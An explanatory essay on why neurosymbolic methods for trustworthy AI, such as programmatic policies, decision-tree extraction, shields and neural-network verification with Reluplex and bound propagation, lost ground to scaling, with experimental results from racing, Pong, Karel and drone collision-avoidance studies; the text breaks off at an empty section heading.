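# Why neurosymbolic routes to trustworthy AI lost ground to scaling, and what they left

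## What neurosymbolic research promised, and what scaling means

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from data, with explicit symbols such as programs, logical rules or proofs. Researchers have built such combinations since at least 1990. Interest revived in the second half of the 2010s, when neural networks could steer cars and beat champions at Go but nobody could explain in detail why a given network acted as it did. Several groups hoped that the symbolic part would make learning systems trustworthy. Over the same years, other researchers got striking results by making neural networks much larger, with very little symbolic structure.

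### A car that steers itself

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It consists of layers of nodes. Each node takes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer and applies a simple function to the result, often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones.

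Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA trained a neural network to steer a car (*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, 2016). They put three cameras behind a windscreen, recorded about 72 hours of people driving, and paired each image with the driver's steering command at that moment. The network, which had about 250,000 parameters, output a steering command for each image, and training adjusted its weights to reduce the squared difference between that command and the driver's. Human drivers rarely leave their lane, so the recordings contained few examples of recovering from a mistake. The team added artificially shifted images, each paired with a command that would bring the car back into position within two seconds. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the network steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns.

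Such a system is an end-to-end model, a single neural network trained to go from raw input to output with no hand-written intermediate steps. The team never explicitly trained it to recognize lane markings, and they wanted to avoid writing "if, then, else" rules about markings, guard rails and other cars. They acknowledged that nobody can cleanly separate the part of the network that detects road features from the part that steers, and they listed methods to verify the network's robustness as future work.

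A car can also learn without a human driver to copy. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and changes its behaviour to collect more. Its policy, usually written π, is the rule it uses to pick an action from what it has observed. The aim is to find the policy with the largest expected total reward, R(π) = E[Σ γⁱRᵢ], where Rᵢ is the reward at step i and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For the car, the reward might combine speed with position on the road.

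The policy may be a neural network or a program, which is a set of instructions in a language with fixed meanings. A steering program might hold the wheel still if the car is within ten centimetres of the middle of the lane, and otherwise turn towards the middle, more sharply the further away the car is. A policy like this, written as a short program in a restricted language, is called a programmatic policy. Such a language, called a domain-specific language, can express only what one kind of task needs. For steering, it might offer only sensor readings, arithmetic and if-then-else.

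A logical rule such as "Whenever the light is red, the car does not enter the junction" excludes some ways of driving but does not specify how to drive.

### Specifications, proofs and the specification gap

A specification is a precise statement, in logic or code, of what a system must or must not do. Formal verification means proving by computer that a system meets its specification for every input in a stated range, whereas testing covers only the inputs tried. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) described the standard procedure. A verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and determines whether the modeled system satisfies the property in the modeled environment. If it does not, the verifier typically gives a counterexample, a sequence of events in which the property fails. Verifiers do much of this work with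 a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical or arithmetic constraints can all hold together. To prove that a self-driving car never comes too close to an obstacle, for example, the solver searches for a situation in which it does. If no such situation exists, the property holds.

Seshia and colleagues thought it straightforward to specify that a car should keep a minimum distance from any object while moving, but saw no easy way to specify the component that tells humans from other objects. They proposed specifying the behaviour of the whole car and leaving the recognition component without an exact specification. The proof then depends more on the assumptions in E about traffic and human drivers, and they wanted the car to check those assumptions as it drove.

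Even a correct proof leaves the specification gap, the difference between what a specification requires and what people wanted. For example, a car that never leaves its parking space would satisfy a specification that only requires it to keep its distance from other cars. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, describes an "intent gap" between what a user means and what a program does. If someone asks for code to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the answer could be 1, 2, 3, 4, or it could be 1, 3, 4 if they wanted every repeated number gone. Only the user can settle which is right. Experts can also miss gaps in a specification. Lahiri describes one for finding the common elements of two lists that expert reviewers had labelled "strong", although a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it.

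To define the gap exactly, let R be the set of input–output pairs that people would accept and R′ the set that the specification allows. The specification is faithful when R′ = R. If R′ contains pairs outside R, a verifier can certify a wrong program; if R′ omits pairs in R, a correct program may fail verification. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often six language models wrote faithful specifications for 581 programming competition problems, and the best model succeeded on 77.8% of them. Competition problems state their requirements unusually fully, with valid inputs and worked examples, whereas nobody has a comparable statement of good driving.

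### Three research programmes

Programmatic reinforcement learning began around 2018 among programming-language researchers. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) replaced the neural policy with a program and tested it on a simulated racing car. Chaudhuri, a co-author, later explained the motive in *Swarat Chaudhuri’s Research Statement*. Neural networks, he wrote, "lack well-defined specifications", which makes it hard to align them with a user's goals and risky to combine them with ordinary software. His field had spent decades developing tools for understanding and checking programs, and he wanted learning systems to benefit from them.

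From about 2016, researchers in formal methods, the discipline that had already brought computer proof to chip design, started instead with the neural network and looked for ways to prove properties of it. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver for networks of ReLU nodes and applied it to prototype collision-avoidance networks for drones. A related group built shields, which are components outside the learned policy that block or replace actions that could break a specification, without examining the network itself.

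Neurosymbolic learning is the oldest of the three and came from AI researchers who worked on logic and knowledge. In 1990 Towell and colleagues compiled hand-written rules into a neural network, then refined the network with data. In 1993 Towell and Shavlik extracted rules from neural networks. This first wave had limited practical impact. A second wave followed in the late 2010s, and Belle and Marcus single out two of its systems in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026). In DeepProbLog, a neural network supplies a logic program with facts and their probabilities. Logic Tensor Networks give logical statements degrees of truth between false and true, so that a network can learn to satisfy them. In both systems, the logic influences how the network trains.

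### The promises of 2021

*Neurosymbolic Programming* (Chaudhuri, Ellis and colleagues, 2021), a survey by six researchers at American universities and Google, is the fullest statement of what the founders hoped for. It describes learning as a search for a program. The program's symbolic parts come with code or at least a partial specification, while its neural parts have no specification in advance. In a program that counts the cars in a photograph, for example, a neural network recognises each car and ordinary code counts them.

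Neurosymbolic researchers expected several benefits over end-to-end learning. The results would be easier to interpret, and programs would suit tasks with many steps better than networks would. An engineer could start training from a rough hand-written controller, which would make training less erratic, and could reuse a trained module in a new task as programmers reuse a library. Learning would also need less data and fewer human labels.

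They were more specific about safety, which they posed as the problem of finding the function f with the lowest loss J(f), a measure of error, among the set S of functions that meet the safety requirement. It is hard to tell whether a candidate belongs to S. Sampling often takes an impractical number of trials to give a strong guarantee, and it gives none for hostile inputs from outside the training data. Verifying a large network was out of reach, and they judged it infeasible to do so repeatedly during training. When the network sits inside a program, one can instead replace it with an arbitrary choice and prove that the surrounding code is safe for every possible choice. For example, if the code around a steering network limits how far the wheel can turn at high speed, one can prove that the limit holds without knowing anything about the network.

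Chaudhuri and colleagues described these as potential benefits and acknowledged the obstacles. They wrote that the programs automatic search could find "tend to be small". Someone also had to design each domain-specific language and write each safety requirement. They said the methods would have to clearly beat the state of the art in at least some important applications, as deep learning had done in speech and vision.

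### Four reasons to trust a learned system

These programmes gave four distinct reasons for trust, and each can fail while the others stand.

**People can read it.** Verma and colleagues argued that a policy written in a high-level language is easier to interpret than a neural network. An engineer who reads the steering program above can see what the car will do when it drifts left, and can object to behaviour that nobody had thought to forbid. This works only if a short program can drive well enough and the search can find it. The quantities in the program must also mean something to the reader, which is easy for engine speed and hard for a million camera pixels. Finally, people must be able to predict the car's behaviour from the text. Verma and colleagues treated programs in their chosen language as interpretable, so they assumed that readers could do this.

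**It is proved safe before use.** The premise is that a proof covers every case in its range, whereas tests cover only some. Katz and colleagues made this argument for networks meant for use on board aircraft, whose failures testing might miss. S, E and Φ must all be accurate, or the proof will be about the wrong thing. The solver also has to finish. Each ReLU node either passes its value on or returns zero, so a naive solver may have to split a network with n such nodes into 2ⁿ separate problems, or about 10⁹⁰ for the 300 nodes in each of their networks. Their method avoids most of the splitting in practice, but the problem remains NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case.

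**A shield enforces rules during use.** *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed a shield that intervenes only when an agent's action would endanger safety. The agent's policy can then be arbitrarily large and opaque, because safety depends mostly on the shield's model of the world. A car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, so the shield must recognize situations from which an accident can no longer be avoided. This requires a simplified model of the car and road that never underestimates what could go wrong. Someone must also have written the rule in terms of things the shield can detect, which is easy for "do not exceed the speed limit" but hard for "do not frighten cyclists".

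**Its structure makes it generalise.** Chaudhuri and colleagues argued that a restricted language helps a system trained on some roads behave sensibly on others. Learning theory gives part of the reason. The number of training examples needed for a given accuracy grows roughly as (C + log(1/δ))/ε², where C measures how varied the candidate functions are, ε is the tolerated error and δ is the tolerated chance of exceeding it. A small language has a small C, so it needs fewer examples. But the formula applies only when new cases come from the same source as the training examples. The argument extends to unfamiliar roads only if the structure built into the language matches the structure of driving. The language must be broad enough to contain a good policy but narrow enough to keep C small.

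The specification gap affects some of the four more than others. Proofs and shields are only as good as the written requirement. Someone reading a program can notice a fault that no requirement mentions. Good generalisation needs no written requirement, but it gives no guarantee.

### Scaling, and how an argument can lose ground

Scaling means improving models by adding parameters, data and computation instead of built-in knowledge. For the car, it means a larger network and more recorded driving, whereas a neurosymbolic researcher would look for a better language or better rules. By 2021 Chaudhuri and colleagues could point to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, 700,000 times as many as the NVIDIA steering network. Such a model contains no program that a person can read, and no internal quantity with an agreed meaning that a rule could refer to. Bojarski and colleagues had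 counted this lack of readable parts as a strength. They argued that engineers choose intermediate steps such as lane detection partly because people can understand them, and that nothing guarantees those steps give the best driving. If they are right, readability reduces performance, and the loss may grow as networks improve. Belle and Marcus reject the view that scaling is all AI needs, though they grant that neurosymbolic methods are no "magic solution for trustworthiness" either.

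A safety argument can go out of use without anyone showing it to be wrong. It is refuted if its premise fails under test, for example if engineers cannot predict what a supposedly readable program will do. But it may instead prove impractical, because the solver takes too long or the safe system drives too badly to be useful. Researchers may also drop it for reasons that have little to do with its merits, such as a shift in funding. Or it may survive in another form, inside systems that its first proponents would not recognise. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) applies the term "neurosymbolic" both to language models that call outside programs and to AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system whose proofs must pass a proof checker, a small trusted program that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Neurosymbolic AI hardly lost ground under a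 definition that broad, but whether the original reasons for trust apply to these systems has to be settled case by case.

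## Policies written as readable programs

Programmatic reinforcement learning relied more than the other neurosymbolic approaches on the idea that people can trust what they can read. Verma and colleagues called their version Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning (PIRL). They tested it mainly in TORCS, The Open Racing Car Simulator, where a policy uses readings from 29 sensors to set a car's acceleration and steering.

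### A language, a sketch and a neural teacher

A PIRL program works on the history of each sensor. The instruction `peek(h, -1)` returns the latest reading of sensor h, and `peek(h, -2)` returns the one before it. `fold` adds up recent readings (the last five in the racing experiments). The rest of the language is arithmetic, comparisons and if-then-else.

Even this small language contains far more programs than a computer can try, and very few of them can drive. People therefore supply a sketch, which fixes the general form of the program and leaves gaps for the search to fill. The racing sketch allowed only programs that switch between PID controllers. A PID controller is a standard engineering formula for keeping a quantity near a target. If eₜ is the error at time t, meaning the target minus the sensor reading, the controller outputs

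c₁eₜ + c₂(eₜ + eₜ₋₁ + … + eₜ₋₄) + c₃(eₜ − eₜ₋₁).

The first term corrects the current error, the second builds up when an error persists, and the third responds to how fast the error is changing. The search had to find the constants, which sensors to use, and the conditions for switching controllers.

Searching directly for high reward works badly, because a tiny change to a program can send the car into a wall. Verma and colleagues instead used a neural network as a teacher, which they called an oracle. Their method, Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), has six steps:

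1. Train a neural network to drive by ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. Let the network drive a lap, and record the sensor histories H and its action in each.
3. Generate a pool of programs that roughly imitate the network, run them in the simulator and keep the one with the highest reward.
4. Let the current program drive a lap, look up what the network would have done in each situation, and add these examples to H.
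5. List programs with a similar structure, shortest first, and tune their constants. Keep the program e with the smallest distance from the network N, which is the sum of ‖e(h) − N(h)‖ over all h in H.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the reward stops rising.

Step 4 matters because a program that drifts slightly off the network's line soon reaches positions the network never visits, so the recorded laps contain no example of how to recover. The team tuned the constants with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next values to try.

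The team also ran the search with parts of the method removed, allowing 12 hours each time. When they removed either the sketch or step 4, no program finished a lap on either training track. Without the neural teacher, the search found a program only for the easier track, and its laps took twice as long as those of the full method. The finished policy contains no neural network, but the search for it relied on one, and on people who already knew that PID controllers could drive the car.

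### The acceleration program

On a track called Aalborg, NDPS found the following rule for acceleration, shown here with its repetitions removed:

```
if -0.001 < TrackPos < 0.001 then target = 0.44
                             else target = 0.40
error = target - RPM
acceleration = 3.97 * error
             + 0.01 * (sum of the last five errors)
             + 48.79 * (error - previous error)
```

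TrackPos is the car's position across the track, from −1 at one edge to 1 at the other. RPM is the engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1. The rule keeps the engine near 0.44 when the car is in the middle of the track and near 0.40 elsewhere. Suppose the engine has been running steadily at 0.42. In the middle, the rule gives 3.97 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.10, or about 0.08, a light push on the accelerator. Anywhere else it gives −0.08, and the car eases off. A second program uses a single PID formula to steer toward the centre line.

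Readers can learn things from the program's text that a lap time would not show. The acceleration rule uses two of the 29 sensors and ignores the road ahead, so its target is the same on a straight as before a sharp bend. The "middle" extends only about five millimetres either side of the centre line on a track ten metres wide, so the first branch can rarely apply. Programs with no if-then-else did almost as well, losing 0.04 seconds a lap on the easier track and about six seconds on Aalborg.

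### Lap times, crashes and proofs

Verma and colleagues trained on two tracks and tested each policy on two others of comparable difficulty:

| Track | Neural policy | Program |
|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 0:54.27 | 1:01.56 |
| CG Track 2 (unseen) | crashed after 1,608 m | 1:40.57 |
| E-Road (unseen) | crashed after 1,902 m | 1:51.59 |
| Aalborg (training) | 1:49.66 | 2:38.87 |
| Alpine 2 (unseen) | crashed after 1,688 m | 3:16.68 |
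| Ruudskogen (unseen) | crashed after 3,232 m | 3:19.77 |

The program was 13% slower than the network on the first training track and 45% slower on the second, but it finished all four unseen tracks and the network finished none. The program also drove farther when sensors failed. When the RPM and TrackPos sensors failed half the time, the network crashed after 21 metres on CG-Speedway-1 and 71 on Aalborg, while the program drove 1,976 and 1,477 metres. When they failed 90% of the time, the program drove 200 and 287 metres, against 17 and 20 for the network.

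The team then proved two properties of the programs. They thought this impractical for their network, which was too large for verifiers such as Reluplex. The first is smoothness. If the last few engine-speed readings differ by less than 0.006 in total, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. They proved a similar limit of 0.11 for steering. The second is that steering commands stay below 101.08 in size and acceleration commands stay between −54.53 and 53.03. Verma and colleagues conceded that these bounds are "not very useful" in TORCS, which already clips both commands to a fixed range. Neither property concerns whether the car stays on the track. Proving that would take a model of the car and the road as well as the program.

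In all these experiments, the simulator supplied symbolic inputs, such as engine speed and track position, as numbers. NVIDIA's steering network had worked from camera images two years earlier. A rule about TrackPos can run on an image only after another component has worked out where the car is, and in practice that component would be a neural network. Verma and colleagues left perception to future work.

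### Trees, better teaching and no template

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) used decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no tests. Its system, VIPER, also imitates a neural network, but weights each state s by V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), where V(s) is the total reward the network can expect from s onwards and Q(s, a) is the total if it first takes action a. The weight is large where a wrong move loses the game and close to zero where any move will do. For the video game Pong, with the positions of ball and paddle given as numbers, VIPER reached a perfect score with a tree of 769 nodes, while imitation without the weights needed 7,967.

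Bastani and colleagues wanted trees because solvers can handle them. They extracted a 31-node tree that played a simplified Pong perfectly in tests, but a solver found that if the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The team examined this case by hand and added one test at the top of the tree. The solver then proved, in under five seconds, that the repaired tree never loses in their model of the game. They also measured how far the inputs could shift before the chosen action changed at five positions in full Pong. This took less than three seconds per position for the tree. For a neural network, Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the positions and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

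An NDPS program also can be no more reliable than the network it imitates. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) repeated the racing experiment 25 times on each of five tracks. The NDPS programs crashed exactly as often as the networks they imitated, from 24% of runs on the easiest track to 92% on the hardest. The paper's method, PROPEL, alternates between adding a small neural correction f to the current program π, trained by reinforcement learning, and searching for a new program that imitates the sum π + f. Because the network stays close to something a program can express, less is lost in the imitation. The paper proves that after T rounds the average cost exceeds that of the best program by an amount of order σ√(1/T + ε) + β, where σ is the noise in the training signal, β its bias and ε the error in imitation. Imitation errors therefore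 do not accumulate from round to round, though the proof assumes that cost is a convex function of the policy, which may not hold for real driving.

PROPEL's programs crashed in 4% to 16% of runs. Part of this reliability came from PROPEL's starting point, a hand-written controller that was very slow but never crashed. When PROPEL started from neural policies instead, the resulting programs failed on several tracks. Transfer to new tracks was also less impressive than in 2018. Of the 20 pairings of a training track with a different test track, the programs finished at least half of the runs on ten, and the neural policies did so on two.

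In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) learned programs without a teacher or a sketch. They worked in Karel, where a simulated robot moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. Karel programs can contain loops and five perceptions, such as whether the square ahead is clear. Their system, LEAPS, first learned from tens of thousands of random programs to convert a program into a list of numbers and back, so that programs with similar behaviour had similar numbers. To solve a task, it sampled lists of numbers, converted them into programs, ran the programs and shifted its sampling towards the lists that earned the highest reward. Trivedi and colleagues trained on small grids and found that the programs often worked on much larger ones, where their neural policies mostly failed.

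### The 2025 re-test

By 2021, several groups had reported that programs generalise better than neural networks. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* that the comparisons had been unequal. They thought the programs might finish unseen tracks in TORCS just because they drove slowly. The acceleration rule above is consistent with this suspicion, since it holds a modest engine speed everywhere.

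They tested the idea by changing the reward for the neural policy, which at each step was

βv cos θ − |v sin θ| − v|d|.

Here v is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the distance from the centre line. The first term rewards progress along the track, and the other two penalise moving sideways and straying from the centre. Verma and colleagues had in effect used β = 1. Rajabpour and colleagues set β = 0.5, which gives speed less weight relative to caution.

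With this reward, neural policies finished all four unseen tracks, though not in every run. Only 13 of 30 training runs on CG-Speedway-1 produced a network that could complete a lap. Of those 13, 76% finished CG Track 2 and 69% finished E-Road. On Aalborg, 4 of 15 runs succeeded, and all four networks finished both Alpine 2 and Ruudskogen. Including the failed runs, about three in ten training runs produced a network that could finish a given unseen track. The networks trained on Aalborg were also faster there than the program, at 2:24 a lap against 2:39. Driving more slowly than the program therefore cannot fully explain their success on unseen tracks, although they were much slower than the original networks.

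For Karel, Rajabpour and colleagues changed what the network could observe. The strongest neural policies on the small grids had received the whole grid, whereas a LEAPS program could sense only the squares next to the robot. The new network was small and simple and received the same few perceptions as the program, plus the robot's last action. The table gives average scores, where 1 is perfect, first on the small training grids and then on grids of 100 by 100:

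| Task | LEAPS program | Network that sees the whole grid | Small network with local view |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 / 0.21 | 0.32 / 0.01 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.29 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 / 0.00 | 0.90 / 0.00 | 0.59 / 0.04 |

The small network matched or beat the programs on every task. It succeeded on large grids except on Harvester, where the LEAPS programs also failed. A local view helps because it encourages strategies that work in a maze of any size, such as following the right-hand wall. The local view was not enough alone, since a more complex network with memory and the same view usually failed on the large grids.

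These results undermine the evidence that policies generalised because they were programs, but they do not refute the idea that restricting a policy helps it generalise. In Karel, the networks succeeded after researchers added a restriction that the programming language already imposed. The low success rate in TORCS also means that a developer would have to train many networks and discard most of them, although NDPS has a similar problem because it needs a good network as its teacher. The re-test did not examine proof or readability, though Rajabpour and colleagues still thought the programs were easier to interpret, which they called an intuition.

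A parking task gave a less clear result. The policy had to get a car out of a tight space, and the test spaces were tighter than those in training. Two of 30 programmatic policies solved every test case and no neural policy did, but the average success rate was 16% for the programs and 18% for the networks.

### Language models as authors of policies

Rajabpour and colleagues argued that researchers should look for tasks where programs have a real advantage, such as those that need a stack or a queue to keep track of places still to explore. They proposed a maze with wide corridors, where following a wall does not work. They searched for a program to solve it using FunSearch, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and versions are kept or discarded based on their scores. After 21 rounds, an open model with 32 billion parameters had produced breadth-first search, a textbook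 algorithm that finds the shortest route in a maze of any size. The program scored 1.00 on both small and large mazes, while a neural policy with memory scored 0.09 and 0.11.

This comparison was unequal too, this time in favour of the program. The researchers described a task in which an agent can sense only the squares around it, but the instructions to the language model explained how to read the positions of all the walls and the goal, so the program could plan its whole route before moving. The experiment shows that a language model can recognise a planning problem and write a good planner, but not that a program would beat a network given the same information.

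*Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) and *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) also apply this kind of search to control tasks. In 2018, one of the main obstacles was that someone had to write a sketch to steer the search towards plausible programs. Language models remove that need because they are trained on a great deal of human code, including controllers and search algorithms. But a general language such as Python lacks the restrictions that two of the original arguments relied on. It can express almost any behaviour, so the choice of language no longer limits how varied the candidates are, and arbitrary Python is much harder to verify than a PID formula or a decision tree.

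Programs in small hand-made languages can still perform well where people already know which quantities and rules to build them from. *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) applies them to job-shop scheduling, which means ordering jobs on factory machines so that all the work finishes as early as possible. Each program chooses among five traditional rules, such as doing the shortest operation first, by computing weighted sums of five quantities, such as the share of machines that are free. The search needs no neural teacher. On the largest problems, with 100 jobs and 20 machines, the programs' schedules took 1.02% longer than the best known ones, compared with 1.70% for the best neural method tested and 3.90% for a conventional solver given an hour. On problems with 15 jobs and 15 machines, the programs did worse than both, at 9.14% compared with 6.50% for the best neural method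 and 0.02% for the solver. People chose the quantities and rules, and Hu and colleagues left discovering such building blocks automatically to future work.

### Can people read the programs?

Verma and colleagues (2018) did not test whether people could read their programs, and wrote that interpretability "cannot be easily demonstrated via experiments". *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that claims about the readability of decision-tree policies had not been tested in experiments with people. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues still found papers that claimed interpretability without trying to evaluate it. Hu and colleagues support their claim of interpretability with a sample program and ChatGPT's explanation of it, which is evidence about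 whether a language model, rather than a person, can read the program.

Length is one reason to doubt that people can read these programs. A person can follow a tree with three nodes, which is enough to balance a pole on a cart, but VIPER's Pong tree has 769. VIPER's tree for a simulated running robot has 9,757 nodes and still scored slightly below the neural network it imitated. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that people cannot work through VIPER's deep trees themselves, even though a computer can always list the tests that led to an action. There is also little theory on how long a good program has to be. Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon (2024), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, proved some of the first upper limits on this length, for worlds made of regions that each allow only certain directions of travel. Even there,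 the shortest route may cross the same region twice in different directions, so a program that assigns one direction to each region can fail.

Kohler and colleagues tried to measure how readable policies are without asking people to read them. They produced about 40,000 small policies by imitating neural networks and translated them into plain step-by-step Python. They used the time each policy took to compute an action as a proxy for the effort of working out one decision, and its size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading it all. Trees did better than neural networks on time, but small networks could do better than trees on size, and no type of policy gave the best balance of performance and readability on every task. Kohler and colleagues checked their measures against earlier user studies, which had found decision trees easier to understand than models that contain equations.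 If the same is true of policies, the PID formulas of 2018 and the weighted sums of Hu and colleagues are among the harder kinds of program to read.

A few studies have tested whether people can predict what a readable policy will do. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a questionnaire in which 15 people received a decision tree, a list of rules and a small neural network for the pole-balancing task, and had to predict what each would do in five situations. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), online participants predicted a car's next moves with and without an explanation. *ReShap* (2026) describes a larger study, in which 50 people used a decision tree to work out its actions in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. Each person had only four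 trials. The study included no other kind of policy, so it cannot show that the tree is easier to follow than an alternative.

In all these studies, readers predict what a policy will do in a given situation. But the safety argument depends on readers being able to spot a fault that nobody told them to look for. Trivedi and colleagues came closest to testing this when they had people debug LEAPS programs by hand, and the edits improved performance. Bastani and colleagues also repaired their simplified Pong tree by reading it, but a solver had first shown them a game that the tree would lose.

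## Proving properties of trained networks

Verma and colleagues proved limits on the commands their racing programs could give, but thought it impractical to do the same for the neural network used to train those programs. Researchers in formal methods tried to verify the networks themselves. If they succeed, engineers can keep whichever network performs best, even if nobody can read it.

### Collision avoidance for drones

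Katz and colleagues tested their solver, Reluplex, on ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft to keep their course or turn away from other traffic. Its developers had stored the advice for every situation in a table of more than two gigabytes. They were concerned about using a table that large on certified aircraft computers, so they explored neural networks as a replacement. The 45 prototype networks together take up less than three megabytes.

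Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time left before the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. It takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs five scores, one for "clear of conflict" and one each for a weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right turn. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU nodes in total.

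Earlier certification methods included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but wrong advice could still hide between them. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties and had Reluplex search for inputs that would violate them. The main results were:

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed value | proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the proofs |
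| Under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice | true for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | both proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | no answer for 1 network | – |
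| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | false for 1 network | 11 hours |

The 35 failures in the second row revealed a fault in the requirement. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may tell an aircraft that is already turning to keep turning even when the intruder is far away, which the team decided was acceptable. In the last row, Reluplex found a real failure, an input for which the network disagreed with the original table. The team said retraining would address it.

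Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers, so Katz and colleagues could not fully guarantee its answers. Their proofs also cover only the advice the networks give, not whether an aircraft that follows it avoids a collision.

### Splitting a network into cases

The difficulty already appears in a network with two ReLU nodes. Let x be a number between 0 and 1, and let the output be

y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5).

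Suppose a network computes y = ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 0.5) for x between 0 and 1, and the specification is that y never exceeds 0.6. The check that requires the least computation finds the range of each term separately. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. The second ReLU receives a value between −0.5 and 0.5, so its output lies between 0 and 0.5, and twice that lies between 0 and 1. This puts y between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. These interval bounds are correct but too wide to prove the specification. No input reaches the upper bound, because it requires both ReLU(x) = 1, which is true only at x = 1, and ReLU(x − 0.5) = 0, which is true only when x is at most 0.5.

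Splitting on the second ReLU excludes such impossible combinations:

- If x is at most 0.5, the second ReLU returns 0. Then y = x, which lies between 0 and 0.5.
- If x is at least 0.5, the second ReLU returns x − 0.5. Then y = x − 2(x − 0.5) = 1 − x, which also lies between 0 and 0.5.

The true range is therefore 0 to 0.5, and the specification holds. The first ReLU needs no split because its input is never negative.

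Within each case the network is a plain linear function, which standard methods handle quickly. But each additional ReLU whose input could be positive or negative may double the number of cases. Reluplex postpones the splits. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, temporarily allows values that violate the ReLU function, and corrects the violations one by one. It splits a ReLU only after correcting it five times. In the ACAS Xu networks, the other ReLUs often settled into one state or the other once Reluplex had split about a tenth of them. Even so, the proofs in the first row of the table took about 1.5 million splits.

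Katz and colleagues proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete by building networks that encode 3-SAT, the problem of finding yes-or-no choices that meet a list of conditions of the form "a or b or c". If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network can add up many such terms to check whether a set of choices meets every condition. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly too, and nobody knows of a method that does.

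### Bound propagation

Newer verifiers compute tighter bounds first to reduce the number of splits they need. Interval bounds don't account for the fact that both ReLUs in the example depend on the same x. Linear bound propagation keeps track of this dependence by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines.

Call the second ReLU r. For x between 0 and 1, the line 0.5x never falls below r, and a line α(x − 0.5) never rises above it, whichever slope α one chooses between 0 and 1. Since y = x − 2r, the line above r gives a lower bound on y:

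y ≥ x − 2(0.5x) = 0.

The line below r gives an upper bound:

y ≤ x − 2α(x − 0.5) = (1 − 2α)x + α.

With α = 0, the upper bound reaches 1 at x = 1, which is no better than before. With α = 0.5, the x terms cancel and the bound is exactly 0.5, which gives the true range without any split.

α,β-CROWN, a verifier from a team led at the University of Illinois, carries such lines through all the layers of a network and tunes the slopes automatically, much as training tunes weights. In deep networks even the best lines usually leave some slack, and the slack grows from layer to layer. Verifiers then turn to branch and bound, which typically works as follows:

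1. Search for a counterexample by repeatedly nudging the input in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation.
2. If none turns up, compute bounds on the output. If the bounds satisfy the specification, the proof is complete.
3. Otherwise, split the problem in two, either at an undecided ReLU or by halving the range of an input, and compute tighter bounds for each part.
4. Discard every part whose bounds satisfy the specification and split the rest again, until no part remains, a counterexample appears or time runs out.

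The β in the name refers to weights that include the split conditions, such as "x is at least 0.5", when calculating the bounds. Graphics processors can compute bounds for many parts at once, but in the worst case the number of parts still doubles with every split.

### The 2026 competition

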